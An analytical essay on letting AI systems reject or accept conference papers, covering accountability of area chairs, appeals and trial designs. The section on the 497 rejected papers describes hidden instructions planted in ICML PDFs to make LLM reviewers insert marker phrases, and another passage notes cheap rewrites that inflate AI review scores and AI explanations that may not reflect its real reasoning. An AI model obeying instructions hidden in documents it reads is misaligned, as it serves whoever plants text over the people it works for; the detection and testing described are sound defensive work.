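Supporters of AI decisions can fairly reply that human reviewing already harms authors, partly because it is slow. Authors who submitted to AAAI-27 in late July waited eight weeks to learn whether they had been rejected early, and up to 18 weeks for a final decision. An AI could reject a paper the next day, so the authors could submit it elsewhere sooner. This would lower R, so a conference could wrongly reject a few more papers and still harm authors less overall.

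How much a quick rejection helps authors depends on where they can submit next. The National Science Foundation workshop report describes AI conferences as an aggressive series of "deadline after deadline", so authors can often resubmit soon. But a quick rejection is little help if the next conference uses the same model and rejects the paper again. It also doesn't help a student who needed an acceptance this year.

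People also write careless reviews, and one may be enough to get a paper rejected. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that among ICLR papers with an average score above 6, reviewers' scores differed more on the rejected papers than on the accepted ones. This suggests that one very negative review can outweigh several good ones. The scores don't show whether the negative reviewer was careless or was the only one to notice a fatal flaw.

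If a conference publishes a bad review, reviewers at the paper's next venue can see it. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 28.4% of authors said they avoid submitting to conferences that release rejected papers and their reviews. Many feared that later reviewers would hold the rejection against the paper, and some said this had happened to them. Others worried about having their ideas stolen or harming their reputation early in their careers. A mistaken AI review would do the same damage if a conference published it.

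Preprints considerably reduce the harm of rejection. A paper on arXiv has a public date, which helps its authors show that they had the idea first, and anyone can read and cite it. But a preprint doesn't replace an acceptance on a CV when an employer counts publications, and it can reveal the authors' identities while the paper is still under review. In Ibrahim and colleagues' data, the disadvantage for less prestigious institutions was 3.4 percentage points among papers with a preprint and 0.2 points among papers without one. The data can't show that any area chair looked up the authors, and authors who post preprints may differ in other ways. If revealing the authors' identities caused the larger gap, an AI that reads only the anonymous paper would treat authors from less prestigious institutions who post preprints more fairly than people do.

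### A hiring proposal that would lower the stakes

How much a false reject harms an author also depends on how employers use acceptances. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, complains that computer science departments too often count papers, which encourages young researchers to publish in the smallest units that a conference will accept. AI makes this worse because it helps people prove theorems and write papers faster, so employers can learn less about a person from a long list of publications.

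In November 2026, Fortnow reported on a statement from a group of theoretical computer scientists about hiring in these conditions. They recommend that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They also recommend testing more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works, for instance by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

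A limit of three papers would reduce what applicants gain from producing many. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) models applicants who choose between deep study, which takes more effort but builds understanding, and shallow study with AI, which takes little effort and produces a lot of output. A committee that counts papers rewards shallow study, while reading three papers and questioning applicants about them gives them more reason to study deeply.

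Under this proposal, one false reject would hardly matter to a candidate with eight recent papers. It would matter more to a candidate with only two, unless the committee was willing to judge unpublished work. The statement refers to works and doesn't say that a conference must have accepted them, so a committee could read a rejected preprint and judge it independently. If committees did this, R would fall for everyone. If R dropped from 3 to 1 in the example of the student's paper, the threshold would rise from 25% to 50%, and the chairs should reject a paper they would previously have accepted.

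Committees probably wouldn't read so carefully. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked each candidate to upload a single paper, and he isn't sure that someone always read it. A committee with hundreds of applications might still use conference acceptances to decide whose three papers to read. Machine learning departments and companies also may not follow the proposal, which comes from theorists.

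Job candidates in the middle of the field have the most to lose from a wrong rejection. *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, predicts that the strongest theory students will still find good positions, while the next tier may struggle more than in the past because many universities have cut or frozen hiring. One more accepted paper is unlikely to change the strongest students' prospects, but it could decide whether a student in the next tier gets an interview.

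## Area chairs as the people who answer for decisions

An author who loses a job offer over a rejection may reasonably want someone to answer for it. At most machine learning conferences, that person is the area chair. If an AI made the decision instead, it would be less clear who, if anyone, could answer for it.

Accountability is a vague word, so it helps to split it into four tests. A person answers for a decision if:

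- they can explain it;
- they had the power to decide otherwise;
- others can question or overrule them;
- they face consequences if they were careless or dishonest.

Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, uses three similar tests for human involvement in automated decisions: controllability, authority and contestability. He was discussing a UK parliamentary committee's report, which concluded in September 2026 that having a "human in the loop" is not enough by itself. The committee wanted that person to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick adds that the person needs enough time, and permission to act on that view.

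### Who could answer for a rejection

| | Can explain the decision | Could have decided otherwise | Others can question or overrule them | Faces consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area chair | Yes, in the meta-review | Yes | Yes, senior area chairs and program chairs can | Yes, for neglect or cheating |
| AI system | Only by generating more text | Only by chance, or if someone changes the system | People can overrule it | No |
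| Vendor of the AI | Not for a single paper | Only by changing the model for everyone | The conference can question it | Lost business |
| Program chairs | The rule, but rarely the single paper | Yes | The body that runs the conference can | Mostly to their reputation |

Conferences can punish area chairs severely. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, if an area chair who is also an author neglects their duties or submits low-quality meta-reviews, ICML may desk-reject every paper they co-authored, whatever its merit. It may also tell other conferences, if they ask, who broke its ethics rules. In a letter about AAAI-27, AAAI (2026) reminded participants that anyone who trades favourable reviews, including an area chair, could face penalties ranging from desk rejection to a ban of several years.

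All of these penalties are for neglect or cheating. Nobody punishes an area chair who reads a paper carefully and rejects it, even if it later turns out to be excellent. That is sensible, because two good committees often disagree about the same paper. But it means area chairs answer for the care they take, not for whether they were right.

Authors also can't question an area chair directly. ICML forbids them to try to find out who handled their paper, with good reason. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, and released the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR (2026) immediately began receiving reports of threats, harassment and attempts at collusion, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. Authors therefore have to send their questions through the conference, so it is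 important that the conference passes them on.

An AI can generate an explanation on request, but Ng and Ng point out in *Human in the loop* that the explanation is just another output. It may describe plausible reasoning that the AI never used. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of research proposals the same score, with a different specific justification for each, which suggests that this worry is realistic. People also invent reasons after the fact, but a good area chair can respond to a follow-up question by going back to the paper and changing their mind if the author is right. The AI reviewers in *ReviewerToo* also changed their verdicts after author responses, but their decisions got worse.

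The vendor knows the model best but is poorly placed to explain an individual decision. At AAAI-26, OpenAI supplied the model, but a team working for the conference wrote the prompts and designed the review process. According to AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, the contract guaranteed that the vendor would not store or log submissions. This protects authors' ideas, but OpenAI couldn't look up a paper to find out why its review went wrong. The conference could investigate, because Biswas and colleagues kept logs from every stage.

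### What conferences say about responsibility

In its overview, AAAI addresses who is responsible when an AI-assisted review is wrong or harmful. It answers that humans make all the decisions and that senior program committee members must exclude harmful content. This makes people responsible for the decision and for removing, say, an offensive remark, but it leaves no one responsible for a polite review that is wrong. If the AI misreads a proof and a busy senior member believes the review, AAAI's answer implies that the senior member is at fault.

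Other conferences hold whoever submits a review responsible for it. ICLR told authors and reviewers that anyone who uses an LLM is ultimately responsible for its outputs. The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a quantum information conference, makes reviewers fully responsible for every review, score and recommendation submitted in their name, and requires them to check any AI analysis they rely on. These rules assume that people can check what the AI produces. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people often can't do this with AI agents, because companies tell users to check the output but give them almost no means of doing it well.

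Cox and colleagues, who are organising CHI 2027, write that no AI system decides whether the conference accepts a paper, but that saying "human in the loop" is not enough. They think people provide a safeguard only if the organisers are clear about what the system produces, who sees its output, what those people should do with it, and what happens when they disagree with it.

CHI's *Papers Review Process* describes a tool that would assess each paper against a rubric and suggest which ones had no realistic path to acceptance. An area chair (CHI calls them associate chairs) would read each of those papers together with the AI's assessment and form their own judgment. If they wanted to reject the paper, two more senior people would have to confirm it, and the authors would get written feedback. So an author could point to three people who had agreed to the rejection. However, seeing the AI's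 assessment alongside the paper would make it harder for the area chair to form an independent opinion. AAAI-27 avoids this problem for reviewers by showing them the AI review only after they have submitted their own.

On August 27, Echtler (2026) publicly asked CHI to release the rubric or prompt for these assisted rejections and to name the LLM. Two days later, Cox and colleagues published their account of the tools, which lists the rubric report as not used in CHI 2027 peer review. CHI had already promised an explanation, so Echtler's request may not have prompted the account. But he asked for the right things, because authors can't seriously question an automated assessment without knowing which model made it and what instructions it was given.

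### The NeurIPS area chair pilot

NeurIPS 2026 tried to make area chairs more answerable before the decision. Under the pilot described in NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, area chairs write a short initial meta-review before the authors respond to the reviews. Most often, they list the concerns the authors must resolve for the paper to have a real chance. Otherwise, they tell the authors that the paper is heading for acceptance, or for rejection unless the reviewers grossly misread it.

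NeurIPS describes the area chair's list of concerns as effectively a promise to the authors that they can ignore any concern not on it. The area chair may still reject the paper if the response is insufficient. Giving reasons before the decision, rather than with the rejection, lets authors correct a mistaken one while the outcome can still change.

The pilot also allows penalties for area chairs whose work is late or poor. Those who are also authors can't see the reviews of their own papers until they have finished their assigned meta-reviews, and neither can their co-authors. If the meta-reviews are late, NeurIPS can withhold the reviews until two days before the response period ends. An area chair who submits demonstrably poor meta-reviews or fails to engage with reviewers, despite support, may have their own papers rejected or be banned from future conferences. The Scientific Integrity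 Chair and the Ethics Board review such cases.

Withholding reviews will probably make area chairs more punctual, though it also penalizes co-authors who have done nothing wrong. The penalties for poor quality are harder to apply. An area chair who pastes the reviews into an LLM and submits the result will be on time, and the meta-review will probably be clear and polite. Anyone who hadn't read the paper would find it difficult to show that the meta-review was poor.

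### How much area chairs decide for themselves

Area chairs have a lot to read and little time to do it. At CHI each handles about 15 papers, close to the average at ICML. Spending two hours on each would take 30 hours, on top of their jobs. In AAAI's timetable for Phase 1 of AAAI-26, senior committee members had five days after the reviews were due to make their recommendations, and area chairs had two more days. The people who supervise area chairs can't check much of their work. ICML's 251 senior area chairs had about 95 main-track papers each, and at CHI one subcommunity chair oversees 10 to 15 area chairs, or roughly 150 to 225 papers.

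Most decisions follow the reviewers' scores. Sharma and colleagues modelled decisions at ICLR 2024 and 2025 and estimated that each extra point in a paper's average score multiplied its odds of acceptance by about 28. One extra point would raise a paper's chance of acceptance from 50% to about 97%. Area chairs therefore have real influence only over papers near the cutoff.

The leak at ICLR 2026 led to an accidental test of how much the choice of area chair matters. ICLR reset the scores to their values before the authors responded, froze the discussions and gave the papers new area chairs, who had to infer how each discussion would have ended. Acceptances still followed the reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years. ICLR takes this as a sign that its response worked. It also suggests that the choice of area chair makes little difference for most papers. But these data can't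 distinguish an area chair who reads a paper carefully and agrees with the reviewers from one who just copies the average score, so they don't show how many area chairs do their job properly.

### How much AI already influences decisions

In the AAAI-26 survey, 13.8% of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. This influence could add up across a committee. If three members read the AI review of each paper, and each independently had a 13.8% chance of changing their mind, at least one would do so on 36% of papers. A changed opinion often won't change the decision, though, and hardly any of the responses came from area chairs. People may also be influenced without noticing.

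At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues ran a randomised trial, which can detect effects that people don't notice. They took 16,877 papers whose authors allowed limited LLM use and moved a random tenth of them to the policy that banned it. Acceptance rates barely differed between the two groups. They also randomised reviewers, and compared the scores on 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups. The average difference was 0.002 points on a six-point scale.

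Many reviewers broke the rules, but the policies still changed their behavior. Pangram's detector classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 35.4% among those allowed some LLM use. About 13 more reviews in every hundred therefore involved AI when some use was allowed, yet scores stayed the same. Perhaps most reviewers used LLMs for wording and kept their own opinions. The trial may also have missed a small effect. Given the number of papers, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 2 percentage points lower under the ban to 3 points higher.

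An older study did find an effect. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) estimated that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024 with AI assistance. Among papers near the acceptance threshold, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. The two results are compatible, because if a fifth of papers are near the threshold, a 4.9-point difference among them is about one point overall, which the ICML trial was too small to detect. However, the ICLR study was not randomised, and LLMs have changed a lot since 2024.

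Area chairs use LLMs about as much as reviewers do. Of the 160 who answered the ICML survey, 46.9% had used one for their duties. Among the 72 who described how, 45.8% used it to synthesise the reviewers' views and 8.3% used it to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Only about 9% of ICML's area chairs responded, so the true figures could be quite different. ICML gave reviewers detailed rules about LLMs but gave area chairs no specific guidance, even though area chairs have more power over the outcome.

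Sharma and colleagues found that ICLR papers whose meta-reviews showed signs of LLM help had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than other papers with the same scores, which would raise an even chance to about 55%. When GPT-4o wrote meta-reviews on its own, it accepted far fewer papers than people did. Following such a model would have made area chairs harsher, so the higher odds don't mean the LLM was deciding. The researchers suggest that lenient area chairs may be more likely to use LLMs, or that area chairs may use them for acceptances, where a summary is enough, and write the rejections themselves.

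These studies suggest that people were still making most of the decisions in 2025 and 2026. This may not last if AI reviews keep improving, because an area chair who has found the AI right about 14 papers has little reason to check its review of the next one. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people came to rely more on AI systems that gave them direct answers, and that this made them worse at spotting even obvious errors later.

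### The 497 rejected papers

ICML 2026 shows how people can answer for a decision that starts with software. Its PDFs contained hidden instructions to include two phrases in the review. ICML picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. Software found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. A person then checked each of these reviews, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

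Of those reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered. ICML rejected the 497 papers they were responsible for, including some that already had a full set of reviews. The area chairs handling these papers did not make the decision. Mao, in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, mentions having one such paper.

The program chairs do well on the four tests. They could explain each rejection by pointing to two odd phrases in a review. They had written the rule and could have chosen a milder one. They defended the decision under their own names in ICML's post, and later corrected the post because it had overstated the number of reciprocal reviewers involved. They estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. The penalty is easier to criticise than the detection, because it also fell on co-authors who may not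 have known how the reviewer was working.

This success doesn't carry over to judging papers. The person checking a flag had only one simple fact to confirm, and could do so in minutes. ICML explicitly made no judgment about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. If an AI decides that a paper's contribution is too small, a person can't check that verdict by looking for particular phrases. They have to know the field and read the paper, which takes almost as long as reviewing it.

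ICLR 2026 used software to look for references to publications that don't exist, but the software was often wrong. For example, it would flag a reference to a real paper if the authors had translated the paper's title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references first, and the program chairs then checked them all again. At least three people looked at a flagged paper before ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal.

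### Whether only a person can answer

The argument for leaving rejections to people runs roughly as follows. A rejection can seriously harm an author, so the author is owed the reasons that actually led to it, and the decision should change if those reasons turn out to be wrong. Whoever decides should also have something to lose, because otherwise authors have no protection against carelessness. An AI may give false reasons and has nothing to lose, so a person has to decide.

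Many reviewers and area chairs hold some version of this view. In the ICML survey, 22.0% of the area chairs who explained why they didn't use LLMs said that peer review is a job for people, whatever AI can do. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay about the ICML rejections, argues that when a reviewer secretly submits an LLM's judgment, the reviewer is only passing it on and nobody is accountable for the result. It proposes that reviewers disclose their AI use on a five-level scale, from help with grammar to delegated judgment, and keep a record of it from the fourth level up. But the essay allows that delegating the judgment might be justified when a submission is obviously worthless.

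One objection is that area chairs may sign decisions without reading the papers. An area chair who rejects a paper on the AI's recommendation alone has not used their power to decide otherwise, and can explain the rejection only by repeating the AI's text. The conference can still punish them, which gives the author someone to blame, but blaming an overworked volunteer doesn't get the paper a proper hearing. An openly automated decision might even be better, because the author would know that no person had read the paper and could ask for someone to do so.

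This objection shows that a signature is worth little on its own, but not that an AI should decide. A conference could instead make sure that area chairs do the work, for example by requiring them to record a short opinion before they see the AI's. That would take time, though, and saving time is one of the main reasons to use AI.

The other objection is that program chairs could be the people who answer for an AI system, since they would choose it. They already answer for simple rules such as page limits, and nobody expects an area chair to weigh the merits of a paper that is too long. They could answer for an AI in the same way, by explaining why they picked that model and cutoff, how they tested it and how many good papers they expected it to reject.

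In this case an author would learn why the conference uses the system, but not why it rejected their paper. "Our system wrongly rejects 5% of good papers, and yours scored below the cutoff" is an honest answer, but it gives the author nothing to dispute. Program chairs would also face weak consequences, because they usually serve for one year and may have left before anyone discovers that the system was rejecting good work. The organisation behind the conference would therefore have to answer for the system with them.

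The argument for human decisions therefore shows only that somebody must be able to answer for each rejection, and that person doesn't have to have made the decision. Program chairs could answer for the system in general if authors could also get a person to look at their paper.

### What an appeal would need

AAAI-26 let authors respond to the AI review as they would to a human one, though this fell short of an appeal. The AI review would not change, but the human reviewers could take the response into account. Authors could also flag major problems in a comment visible only to senior committee members and those above them. Authors rejected in Phase 1, however, had no chance to respond, even if a wrong AI review had contributed to the rejection.

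If an AI made the decision, an appeal would need at least the following:

- **Specific reasons.** The authors have to know which flaws led to the rejection. A score alone gives them nothing to answer.
- **A record.** The conference should keep the model version, the prompt, the full output and the cutoff, so that someone can find out what happened.
- **A fresh reader.** A qualified person should read the paper and form an opinion before seeing the AI's verdict. Running the same model again would mostly repeat its mistakes.
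- **The power to accept.** The reader must be able to reverse the decision, which means the conference has to keep some places free.
- **Enough time.** Authors need an answer before the next conference's deadline, or the appeal costs them as much as the rejection did.

Hearing from authors before rejecting their papers would be better still. NeurIPS did this for 123 position papers when it asked their authors for evidence of human engagement.

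Handling appeals would take a lot of work, but less than reviewing every paper. ICML 2026 had 18,109 rejected or withdrawn papers. If a tenth of those had led to appeals, the four program chairs would have had about 450 each, far too many to handle. The 1,728 area chairs would have had about one each. Even if half had led to appeals, each area chair would have had about five papers, roughly a third of the present load, and could have spent several hours on each. Conferences could reduce the number of appeals by asking authors to identify a specific error, much as the NeurIPS pilot asks authors whose papers are heading for rejection whether the reviewers grossly misread them.

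Some mistakes would still get through. A student submitting a first paper may believe a confidently worded AI review and give up where an experienced professor would appeal. And no author will appeal a wrong acceptance.

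## What evidence would justify giving AI the decision

Appeals can correct some of an AI's mistakes, but a conference would first need reason to think that the AI makes few enough of them. Two position papers from 2026 discuss how a conference could establish this. Both respond to the shortage of good reviewers, but one proposes putting AI in charge of the first pass soon, while the other proposes keeping it out of acceptance decisions until it has passed much stricter tests.

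### The case for an AI first pass

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Let Papers Flow*, want conferences to have AI run the first pass of review under human governance. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI tools make papers cheaper to produce, so submissions will keep growing.
2. Some of this growth is good for science, because it brings replications, negative results and narrow findings that researchers used to leave unpublished.
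3. Conferences can't recruit their way out. NeurIPS 2025 already needed about 22,400 reviewers, chairs and organisers, and its program chairs said the process was getting noisier.
4. Fairness means giving every paper the same rules and the same route to human attention, not the same number of human hours.
5. Software should therefore check every paper, and people should spend their time where the checks leave doubt.

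The software would write a report instead of giving a score. In an invented example, a paper claims that a new training method beats the standard one by 12%. The software confirms that the paper is anonymous and that its code runs, flags a missing comparison with a closely related method, and sends the paper to an expert.

He et al. reject what they call a "sovereign" AI judge and say that people keep final accountability. But in their division of labour, people make the final judgment only on escalated or borderline papers. Low-risk papers would enter a certified record without that human judgment, so the AI would in effect have decision authority over them.

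They also give a formula for when this saves effort. Let h₀ be the hours people now spend on a paper, h₁ the hours they would spend on an escalated one, w the value of an hour, and c the average cost per paper of computing and of the AI's mistakes. The AI first pass is cheaper if the share of papers it escalates is below

h₀/h₁ − c/(h₁ × w)

Suppose a paper takes 12 hours of reviewing today and an escalated paper would take 18. If an hour is worth $100 and the first pass costs $180 per paper, the first pass saves money as long as it escalates fewer than about 57% of papers.

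He and his colleagues add that as human time becomes more valuable, the second term shrinks towards zero. That is true only if the cost of a mistake stays fixed. Much of that cost is also human time, such as the weeks a reader spends building on a wrong result, so it would rise with w. On the other hand, the formula includes the cost of the AI's mistakes but not the cost of mistakes by human committees.

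The proposed measures for live pilots are turnaround, queues, workload, committee size and how often the AI escalates a paper unnecessarily. They omit how often the AI clears a paper it should have escalated, even though the proposal's formula includes that mistake and it is the one people are least likely to notice on their own.

### The case for testing first

Baumann and colleagues argue that a conference should test AI reviewers as rigorously as any other high-stakes system before using them, because one acceptance can change a career. They set two necessary conditions. The AI must preserve the variety of opinion of a committee, and authors must not be able to raise their scores without improving the science. They conclude that current systems fail both, since AI reviews are too alike and an automatic rewrite costing about 25 cents raises a paper's score.

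They add three requirements for deployment:

- The conference has to attack the system deliberately, to see how easily authors could manipulate it.
- The system has to be accurate, with an acceptable rate of false alarms. They cite rates of up to 35% for current error-finding tools.
- The conference has to publish the prompts, the model versions and how it uses them.

Baumann and colleagues argue that even a system that met every requirement would not justify full automation, because researchers would still have to agree on who is responsible for failures and how much oversight to give up for speed. Researchers might also reject full automation. In a survey the paper cites, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

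That last step is partly a question of values, which no experiment can settle, though a conference could put it to a vote. The two conditions are vague because neither specifies a number. Varied reviews are only a means to good decisions, so a conference loses nothing when reviewers agree because they are all correct.

The accuracy requirement is also in some tension with Baumann and colleagues' reply to people who call AI less biased, which is that no ground truth for paper quality exists. Without one, nobody can validate an AI's accuracy on quality either. Their own examples are errors in proofs and statistics, which people can check, but that leaves no test for novelty and significance.

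The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. He and colleagues would introduce AI in stages, starting with feedback to authors and format checks, and Baumann and colleagues support live trials. They praise a randomised study at ICLR 2025, covering more than 20,000 reviews, in which 27% of the reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews revised them. The two groups mainly disagree about whether a person has to judge a paper in which the AI has found no problem. The answer depends largely on how often the AI would be wrong about such papers, which a conference could measure.

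### A standard for each role

How much a conference can measure depends on what it asks the AI to judge. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) sorts reviewing criteria by whether a reliable answer exists when the committee decides. Reviewers can check fairly reliably whether a paper reports everything it should, and they can partly check its correctness and reproducibility. Wang and colleagues think no reliable answer exists yet for novelty, significance or fit with the venue.

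One proposal is for conferences to limit the power of each judgment instead of waiting for better reviewers. For example, a reviewer could not recommend rejection based on a criticism until someone independent had checked it. Novelty may be easier to check than this proposal assumes, since a literature search can sometimes show that an idea is old. But the principle suits AI well, because an AI can write a convincing criticism of almost anything.

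The evidence a conference needs should therefore grow with the AI's authority:

| Role of the AI | What the conference should know first | How it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback | Authors find it useful and papers stay confidential | Author surveys and spot checks |
| Advisory review | It does not make human decisions worse | Randomly giving some reviewers access to it |
| Score | It ranks new papers about as well as another human reviewer | Sealed scores on undecided papers |
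| Early rejection | It turns away few papers that met the standard | Blind experts reading a random sample of its rejections |
| Verdict on clear cases | It also lets in few bad papers, even when authors write for it | The same check on acceptances, plus deliberate attacks |
| Verdict on all papers | It decides at least as well as a committee, including near the cutoff | An AI committee beside two human ones, then random assignment |

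Private feedback has roughly met its standard. ICML offered it on about 4,500 papers in January 2026, usually within half an hour, and only the authors could see it. Guo's comparison with a third human reviewer is promising early evidence for scores. Nobody has published the evidence required for the last three roles. For scores and the roles above them, a conference would also have to repeat the tests for each new version of the model, because versions can differ a lot in strictness.

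### Sealed verdicts

The cheapest serious test leaves the review process as it is. When submissions close, the organisers commit to a model, a prompt and an acceptance rate, then run the AI on every paper. They seal the file of verdicts and publish a digital fingerprint of it, so anyone can later confirm that it hasn't been changed. Reviewers and area chairs then work as usual, and the organisers open the file after announcing the decisions.

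Guo's registered test on ICLR 2027 follows the same principle for scores.

AAAI-26 could have run a much larger test, with nearly 23,000 papers. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) left all decisions to humans, but storing AI ratings in a sealed file would not have broken that rule, because nobody could have used them.

Sealed verdicts show how often the AI and the committee disagree, but not which of them was right. They also apply to papers that authors wrote for human reviewers. Once an AI decides, authors will write for the AI, and Hullman doubts that anyone can predict their behavior well.

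### An AI committee beside two human ones

The rate at which an AI disagrees with a human committee means little unless it is compared with the rate at which two human committees disagree. A conference could measure both by adding an AI to a consistency experiment, so that human committee A, human committee B and the AI each decide on the same papers independently. If the AI disagrees with A about as often as B does, then replacing A with the AI would change about as many decisions as replacing A with B.

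Such a trial needs a margin. Suppose the conference will accept an AI that disagrees with a human committee at most 5 percentage points more often than a second human committee does. Two human committees disagree on about 26% of papers, the 2014 figure that Huang also uses as a benchmark. In the simplest version, one group of papers gets two human committees and another group gets one human committee and the AI. Each group, or arm, then needs

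n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.26 × 0.74 / 0.05² ≈ 950 papers

The value 1.645 limits the chance of approving an AI that is really 5 points worse than a second committee to 5%. The value 0.842 gives an AI that is exactly as good as that committee an 80% chance of passing.

The experiment would need 1,900 papers, about 8% of ICML 2026's submissions, and only 950 of them would need a second human committee. NeurIPS gave 882 papers a second committee in 2021, so this is feasible. An experiment the size of the 2014 one, with 166 papers per arm, could not have tested a margin smaller than about 12 points.

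The trial needs fewer papers if A, B and the AI each decide on every paper. When B and the AI reach the same verdict, they both agree or both disagree with A, so only papers on which B and the AI differ affect the comparison. If they differ on 26% of papers, the trial needs about 640 papers in total.

A 5-point margin is generous, since at ICML's size it amounts to more than 1,200 papers. But a 1-point margin would require nearly 24,000 papers per arm, almost as many as ICML received in total.

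An AI that rejected everything would probably pass this test, so the conference has to make the AI accept the same share of papers as people do. *APRES* did this by having LLMs rate papers on a common scale and accepting the top 25%.

Even when an AI system and a conference accept the same share of submissions, the overlap between their accepted papers can mislead. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) tested a system that ranks papers by having GPT compare them in pairs. The system accepted 41.0% of the papers that ICLR 2024 had accepted, which the study calls roughly on par with the 48.0% overlap between two NeurIPS committees. But the system also accepted 27% of the papers ICLR had rejected (1,317 of 4,923), while the second NeurIPS committee accepted only about 15% of the papers the first had rejected. The human committees were therefore much better at picking out each other's accepted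 papers than the GPT system was at picking out ICLR's.

Researchers could run a small version of this trial now. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) analyses 298 public papers from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, each with the reviews and decisions of both committees. An AI could judge them all in a day. However, current models' training data may include information about these papers, and a sample of 298 is too small to test a margin much narrower than about 7 points.

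A larger trial would still measure agreement rather than quality, so it couldn't show whose mistakes were worse or reveal a bias shared by the AI and both committees.

### Random assignment and blind experts

To compare AI decisions with human ones, a conference could randomly assign papers whose authors agree to take part, half to a human committee and half to an AI whose decisions take effect but can be appealed. Experts would later read a random sample of accepted and rejected papers from both groups and judge which ones deserved a place, without knowing who decided or what the decision was.

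ICML's trial of its two LLM policies shows that a conference can randomise at this scale, but also that reviewers may not follow a ban on LLMs. Kim and colleagues report that, for papers moved at random to the ban, Pangram's detector classed only 58.8% of the reviews as human-written. If reviewers behaved the same way in the new trial, it would compare an AI with people who often use AI themselves.

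Experts are the main expense. If two experts each spent six hours per paper, slightly more than the scientists in the *Nature* study did, 1,900 papers would take 22,800 hours. A cheaper study would get both an AI and a human verdict on 950 papers and send experts mainly the papers where the verdicts differed. If that happened on 26% of papers, reviewing those would take about 3,000 hours. The experts would also need to review a sample of the other papers to find mistakes that the AI and the committee had both made.

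Another AI would be a poor substitute for human experts in evaluating an AI's decisions. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had AI models judge the significance of reviewers' criticisms. Measured by Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement was 0.83 to 0.88 with each other but only 0.43 to 0.55 with scientists. A panel of AI judges might therefore approve an AI's decisions for reasons that scientists don't share.

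Human experts disagree about significance too, so they can't settle every close case. They may also recognise accepted papers that have been published, unless they read the submitted versions before the conference announces its decisions. Authors who volunteer for a trial may differ from those who don't. A one-year trial also can't show what authors will submit after several years of writing for an AI reviewer.

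### Leaving some of the questions to people

A conference could also have the AI assess some aspects of each paper and people assess the others. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) splits reviewing into ten aspects, including clarity, reproducibility and originality. In its system, the AI scores all ten, a human reviewer judges only a few, and a statistical model uses both to predict the paper's average review score.

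Asking people about the aspects on which they disagree most with the AI works badly, because some large disagreements are easy to correct. Suppose the AI rates every paper's clarity two points higher than people do. The conference can fix this by subtracting two points. But if the AI gives nearly every paper a 7 for originality while people's ratings range from 3 to 9, no adjustment can recover what people think, so the conference has to ask them.

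For each aspect of a paper, Tan and colleagues consider how much of the variation in human ratings the AI's assessments don't explain, and how well that unexplained part predicts the overall score. An aspect is worth having a person rate only if both are high.

They tested this on 3,408 ICLR papers from 2019 and 2021, using three inexpensive models. When limited to three aspects for humans to judge, the method chose the same ones for every model: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. Predicted scores were off by an average of 0.475 points using GPT-5-mini's assessments and human judgments on those three aspects, compared with 0.481 using human judgments on all ten aspects and no AI. Combining human judgments on the three aspects with the AI's assessments predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.871 to 0.906, compared with 0.665 to 0.810 for the AI's assessments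 alone.

The results are probably overstated, because Tan and colleagues had an LLM extract judgments of single aspects from existing reviews and then predicted the scores in those same reviews. They did not ask anyone to judge the aspects separately. In a stricter test, they used one reviewer's judgments to predict the average score of the others. Using three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the improvement over AI alone that using all ten did.

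The study supports shorter review forms more than automated decisions. An acceptance decision depends mostly on the three aspects left to people, so the AI would gain little authority. A reviewer has to read the whole paper whether the form has three questions or ten, and Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved. They say that using their predictions to accept or reject papers automatically would be a misuse, and they recommend full human reviews of a random sample to catch what the AI misses.

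Their method also never chose ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mention it. They advise conferences always to leave ethics to people, because ethical problems, though rare, can be serious.

### Clear rejections and clear acceptances

Letting AI decide on whole papers would save more time, and the obvious place to start is with the papers it is most confident about. The evidence for letting it decide clear acceptances appears strong. When GPT-4o wrote meta-reviews for ICLR papers, it accepted 44, all of which people had accepted.

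However, 44 correct acceptances don't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate were 6.6%, the chance of seeing no errors in 44 cases would still be about 5% (0.934⁴⁴), so the result is compatible with any error rate up to about 6.6%. If an AI accepted 3,000 papers at that rate, about 200 would be mistakes. To bring the upper limit below 1%, the AI would need 299 correct acceptances in a row. GPT-4o also had the human reviews to guide it.

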